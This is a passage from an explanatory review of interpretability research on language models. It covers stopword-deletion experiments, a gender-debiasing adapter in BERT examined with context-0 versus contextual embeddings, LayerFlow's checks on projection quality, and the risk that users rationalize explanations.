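| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8% | 38.6% | 34.7% | 37.7% |
| MMLU | Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 41.3% | 35.9% | 39.2% |
| MMLU | Llama-3-8B | 43.0% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 40.3% |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2% | 35.6% | 33.2% | 34.6% |
| BABILong-4k | Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0% | 38.6% | 33.4% | 38.7% |
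| BABILong-4k | Mistral-7B | 37.3% | 36.8% | 32.4% | 31.2% |
| BABILong-4k | Llama-3-8B | 38.8% | 38.9% | 33.1% | 36.0% |
| BABILong-4k | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6% | 34.8% | 32.6% | 30.8% |

Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that models often store important context in these tokens. The results fit the 2022 conjecture but are weak evidence for it. Many stopwords, such as "in" and "and", carry meaning of their own, so deleting them removes information from the text. Text without function words also differs from the text the models learned from, which could lower accuracy even in the GPT-4o condition. Articles are the fairest test, because they carry little meaning and belong to the class that shifts strongly in BERT. Deleting them lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points on MMLU and by 0 to 3.4 points on BABILong-4k.

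Training could plausibly lead left-to-right models to store context in function words. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens* that most training error comes from predicting the content words that follow function words. To predict what comes after "the", a model has to gather clues from the earlier text at the position of "the". BERT is trained to fill in gaps instead, so this explanation does not directly apply to it.

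Even among left-to-right models, the importance of function words varies. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) replaced function words with line breaks and measured whether this damaged later predictions more than replacing the same number of content words. Replacing prepositions did more damage at 16 of the 21 distances tested in OPT-1.3B, but at none in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Replacing articles did more damage at fewer than half of the distances in all three models tested. The estimates varied by up to a factor of two between identical runs.

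Models also differ in how much they rely on punctuation. According to *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), GPT-2 could still answer questions when researchers set almost all embeddings in layers 7 to 11 to zero, as long as they kept those of full stops and question marks. In a DeepSeek model, punctuation was both sufficient and necessary only in the first layer, and in a Gemma model it was never both.

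## How far can a picture of an embedding space be trusted?

Most of the findings so far come from embeddings of words in real sentences. Some researchers instead use context-0 embeddings, made by giving the model each word alone. In one of the group's studies, the two kinds of embedding led to opposite conclusions about gender bias. *Visual Comparison of Language Model Adaptation* (Sevastjanova, Cakmak and colleagues, 2022) presents a workspace for comparing versions of BERT that differ only in their adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that fit a trained model to a new task while the original parameters stay fixed. By 2022, developers had shared almost 400 adapters in a public repository, so someone choosing one needed a way to see what else it had changed.

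### An adapter that seemed to reverse a bias

Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš (2021), in *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models*, had trained one of these adapters to remove gender bias from BERT-base. In a copy of their training text, they swapped the words in 193 pairs, such as "actor" and "actress" or "his" and "her". They then trained the adapter to fill in hidden words in both versions, about 105 million sentences in total. In the combined text, a profession that had mostly appeared near male words appeared equally often near their female counterparts.

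Most of their tests showed less bias afterwards. The exception was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), in a version that compares male and female terms by how close they are to science words such as "algebra" and art words such as "poetry". The association of a single term $t$ is

$$s(t,X,Y)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\cos(t,x)-\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\cos(t,y)$$

where $X$ is the set of science words and $Y$ the set of art words. The test adds up the associations of the male terms and subtracts those of the female terms. In an invented example, "man" has an average cosine of 0.50 with science and 0.40 with art, and "woman" has 0.45 and 0.50. Their associations are 0.10 and −0.05, and the difference of 0.15 is a bias in the stereotypical direction. BERT without the adapter had no significant bias on this test. With the adapter, the bias appeared to be inverted.

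WEAT, which dates from 2017, needs a single embedding for each word. Lauscher and colleagues therefore used context-0 embeddings, which they got by placing each word alone between the two special markers that normally open and close a text.

Two experts in language processing then examined the adapter in the workspace. The workspace's main chart places each word by its average cosine similarity to two opposing word lists, such as male pronouns on one axis and female pronouns on the other. With context-0 embeddings from the upper layers, names in plain BERT were slightly but not significantly closer to male pronouns. With the adapter, most names, even male ones, were closer to female pronouns. The experts saw similar patterns for other words, including country names.

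The inversion disappeared when Sevastjanova and colleagues switched to embeddings from real sentences. The workspace computes these by averaging a word's embeddings at each layer over up to 300 sentences from Yelp reviews. In plain BERT, names were closer to pronouns of the same gender. With the adapter, neither the similarity chart nor a PCA projection separated the genders. They concluded that the adapter had eliminated the gender information and that the inversion was an artifact of context-0 embeddings.

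One good reason to distrust context-0 embeddings is that BERT learned from running text, so a word on its own is an unnatural input. These embeddings also do very badly on standard tests of word embeddings, according to *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021). Averages over many sentences are a better substitute. Ethayarajh found that single embeddings derived from a word's many contexts often beat GloVe on such tests.

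The claim that the gender information is gone has weaker support. A PCA map shows only two directions, so gender information could remain in the others. The similarity chart uses all 768 dimensions but compares averages, which can hide a small, consistent difference. A probing classifier would be a stronger test, and the experts suggested adding one to the workspace. They would trust a pattern more if a projection and a classifier both showed it.

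The inversion in the chart also differs slightly from the one that WEAT measures. The WEAT score reverses only if the adapter changes the associations with science and art by different amounts. If the adapter moved all words closer to female terms by the same amount, the score would not change. In the example above, adding 0.10 to both cosines for "woman" still gives an association of −0.05. The chart therefore shows a related oddity of context-0 embeddings but does not reproduce the result of Lauscher and colleagues.

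In another part of the study, the authors inferred from context-0 embeddings that models get gender from the sentence and do not encode it in the name, because these embeddings mostly did not separate names by gender. The exception was an adapter for classifying sentiment, whose embeddings did separate them, perhaps because its training examples included phrases of one or two words. Learning to classify sentiment is unlikely to have taught the adapter which names are female. It is more likely that BERT already held this information and the context-0 embeddings of the other versions did not show it.

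The two experts co-authored the paper and had helped define what the workspace should do, so their praise for its ease of use is not independent evidence. Their findings still show what a skilled user can do with it.

Even when a projection accurately shows groups in the embeddings, those groups may come from how the embeddings were computed. In an adapter trained to recognise names, a PCA map of context-0 embeddings showed four groups: common personal names, rare ones such as "Nevaeh", short country names, and long ones such as "Trinidad and Tobago". The experts displayed all 768 values of each embedding as a column of coloured cells and found similar patterns within each group, so the groups were not an artefact of PCA. But BERT splits rare and long names into pieces, and the workspace averages the pieces' embeddings. The authors acknowledge that this averaging may have created the groups.

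### How LayerFlow checks its own maps

*LayerFlow* (Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues, 2025) addresses the distortions that projections introduce. It keeps LMExplorer's linked maps but merges the lines between layers into broad bands, which makes it easier to see words change groups. It offers PCA, UMAP and Aligned UMAP, and can show two of them at once.

The paper distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Transformation uncertainty comes from reducing 768 numbers to two. Representation uncertainty concerns the resulting picture, which is one of many possible and may group points that do not belong together. Interpretation uncertainty arises when a person has to guess what the members of a group have in common. The first two overlap, since both concern differences between the picture and the full space.

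To help users check where the map differs from the full embedding space, LayerFlow clusters the points twice, once by their positions on the map and once by their full embeddings, and can outline both sets of clusters. Where the outlines agree, a visible group is more likely to exist in the full space. A distance matrix, a grid with a row and a column for each point, uses colour to show how far apart each pair is, both on the map and in the full space. The tool can also draw a line from each point to its nearest neighbours in the full space. Long lines between separate groups mean that the map has pulled apart points that are neighbours in the full space.

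For each layer, the tool picks whichever of several clustering rules gives the most clearly separated groups. Words may therefore appear to regroup between two layers only because the rule changed.

LayerFlow also colours points by the quality of their surroundings, using eight established measures and two new ones, a false positive rate and a false negative rate. For each point, the tool counts its companions, the other members of its cluster in the full space. It then collects the same number of nearby points on the map, moving outwards along a tree of short links that connects all the points. Companions it collects are true positives (TP), and companions it misses are false negatives (FN). Other points are false positives (FP) if collected and true negatives (TN) if not.

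$$\text{FPR}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}\qquad \text{FNR}=\frac{FN}{FN+TP}$$

Each wrongly collected point takes the place of a missed companion, so the two kinds of error are equally numerous. The rates differ because the first divides by the number of outsiders and the second by the number of companions. Three invented cases with 150 points show how much this matters:

| Cluster size in the full space | Wrong points collected | False positive rate | False negative rate |
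| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 3 of 14 | 3/135 = 0.02 | 3/14 = 0.21 |
| 15 | 14 of 14 | 14/135 = 0.10 | 14/14 = 1.00 |
| 145 | 3 of 144 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/144 = 0.02 |

The false positive rate stays low when clusters are small, even if every neighbour on the map is wrong, but a few errors make it very high when one cluster contains almost everything. A low false positive rate is therefore weak evidence that a map can be trusted unless the false negative rate is also low.

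For interpretation, LayerFlow labels each cluster with its most common feature, such as a part of speech or a recurring phrase near the word, and shows a certainty score:

$$\text{certainty}=\left(\frac{\text{points with the label in the cluster}}{\text{points with the label overall}}\right)^2\times\left(\frac{\text{points with the label in the cluster}}{\text{points in the cluster}}\right)^2$$

Suppose a label applies to 8 of a cluster's 10 points and to 16 points overall. Its certainty for that cluster is (8/16)² × (8/10)² = 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16. The certainty reaches 1 only if every point in the cluster has the label and no point outside it does. It is not the probability that the label is correct. If all the nouns are split evenly between two clusters that contain nothing else, "noun" is correct for every point but gets a certainty of only 0.25 in each cluster.

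### Four words in BERT

A computational linguist used LayerFlow to explore how BERT represents "strike", "cell" and "post" in sentences from the Groningen Meaning Bank, a collection of English texts. For "strike", the linguist compared Aligned UMAP and PCA maps of two middle layers. Aligned UMAP produced three distinct groups, including one for hunger strikes, that mostly matched the full embedding space. On the PCA map, many lines between nearest neighbours ran from one group to another, so that map alone would have given a poor idea of which uses of "strike" BERT represents similarly.

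PCA did much better with "cell". Its first direction separated mobile phones from the other senses. In layers 2, 4 and 5, its second direction separated biological cells from prison cells, and in layers 4 and 5 the phrase "cell block" formed its own group. Aligned UMAP also kept these senses apart but placed them close together, and the clustering merged them into one group. This lowered the quality score, although the linguist judged the map sound.

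The sense labels in this case came from GlossBERT, which is itself built on BERT, so their match with the groups is less independent than a match with human labels would be. The "cell block" group also suggests that some of the separation reflects recurring phrases as well as meaning.

The quality scores were hardest to interpret for "post". The false positive rate was high for many points in the first nine layers, while the false negative rate was high mainly in layers 6 to 9. In the early layers, the embeddings of "post" were all very similar, and the clustering put nearly all of them in one cluster. A few misplaced points are then enough to cause a high false positive rate, as in the last row of the table.

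Aligned UMAP had split the same points into several groups based on small differences. The linguist compared these groups with the distance matrices and found some agreement, but the differences were too small for strong conclusions. The neighbour lines confirmed that many points were in a different group from their nearest neighbour, so the clustering did not explain all of the poor scores.

The authors used the word "active" to try to replicate earlier findings about syntax. BERT's middle layers separated uses before a noun ("active volcano") from uses after a verb ("the volcano is still active"), in line with LMFingerprints. The authors cite the low false positive rate as confirmation, but the neighbour lines are better evidence, because they show only one or two points in a different group from their nearest neighbour in the full space.

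These cases show that no projection is best for every word, and that a bad score can come from the map, the clustering or the data. They do not undermine the 2021 study's self-similarity scores, because LMExplorer computed those from the full embeddings and used the Aligned UMAP maps only to display them. Patterns seen only on a map need the extra checks.

LayerFlow's evaluation was small. It covered only BERT, with up to 150 points per layer, and the case studies involved one linguist. Three visualization experts gave feedback on the design. They found the quality scores among the hardest parts to interpret and wanted to see which neighbours had caused a bad score. Sevastjanova and colleagues did not test whether people make fewer mistakes with these checks than with a plain map.

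### Faithful to what?

Even a perfect map could mislead someone who reads too much into it. In the position paper *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* (2022), Sevastjanova and El-Assady argue that this danger is especially great with language. People understand text by intuition, so when an explanation of a language model has gaps, they fill them with what they know about language. The authors call this rationalization. To avoid it, they say, an explanation must be faithful to the model, complete, and suited to the user's mental model, meaning the user's own idea of how language works. They set out what can happen otherwise:

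| Explanation | User's response | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful and complete | Already agrees, or changes their mind | True understanding |
| Faithful and complete | Refuses to change their mind | Rationalization |
| Unfaithful | Accepts it and changes their mind | Rationalization |
| Unfaithful | Remains sceptical | No understanding, but less harm |
| Incomplete | Varies | Partial understanding, rationalization or no effect |

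The scheme is a thought experiment, though the authors cite a study in which even random heatmaps over a text increased people's trust in a model's predictions. They start from the disputed claim that language models learn the form of language but not its meaning, but their argument depends only on the weaker claim that models and people process language differently.

The scheme leaves out the case where an unfaithful explanation agrees with what the user already believes. This may be the most dangerous case, because the user has no reason to doubt the explanation. A linguist who expects BERT to separate the senses of "cell" is less likely to question a map that shows them separated.

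Completeness is the hardest of the three conditions to defend. Sevastjanova and El-Assady admit that it may be impossible in some cases, and they cite research showing that people rarely expect an explanation to give every cause. More usefully, they advise designers to quiz users on what they have understood, and to contrast explanations that start from a hypothesis with open-ended exploration. They warn that probing classifiers, which are usually black boxes themselves, can also encourage rationalization. That warning is compatible with the experts' request for probes in the adapter workspace as long as the probes serve as a second opinion.

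In the 2026 interview with iMEdD, El-Assady asked that explanations be faithful and comprehensible, but not that they be complete. Her lab's approach, which she calls "contextual interactive explainability", lets people ask questions about a model while they use it and adapts the content, timing and medium of the answers to the audience.

The group's tools compute similarity scores from a real model's embeddings, and LayerFlow helps users notice when a map doesn't match those embeddings. The tools are faithful only in this limited sense, because the scores show which embeddings resemble each other, not which information the model uses to make a prediction. The 2021 conclusion that BERT fails on words like "must" is an example of the gap-filling that the 2022 position paper warns about.

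The adapter workspace comes closest to connecting embeddings with model behaviour. One of its charts shows how often a sentiment classifier labels sentences containing a given word as negative. Users can compare this rate with the word's embedding, but they cannot change the embedding and see whether the prediction changes.

There is less evidence on comprehensibility. The experts who tried the adapter workspace and LayerFlow mostly liked them, but neither evaluation included the kind of quiz recommended in the position paper. Users of both tools also need to know what an embedding is, so the tools suit researchers better than the wider public.

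Other recent tools test causes more directly. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal numbers down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Users can strengthen or suppress a feature in Google's Gemma 2 and see how the output changes. Strengthening a feature for "plant" made the model continue a sentence about a garden with more botanical words, although the feature also responded to "plant" meaning a factory. In *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (2024), Cheng, Zouhar, El-Assady and colleagues leave the model's internals aside. They remove or replace whole phrases in a prompt, keeping it grammatical, and estimate from the changed answers how much each phrase mattered.
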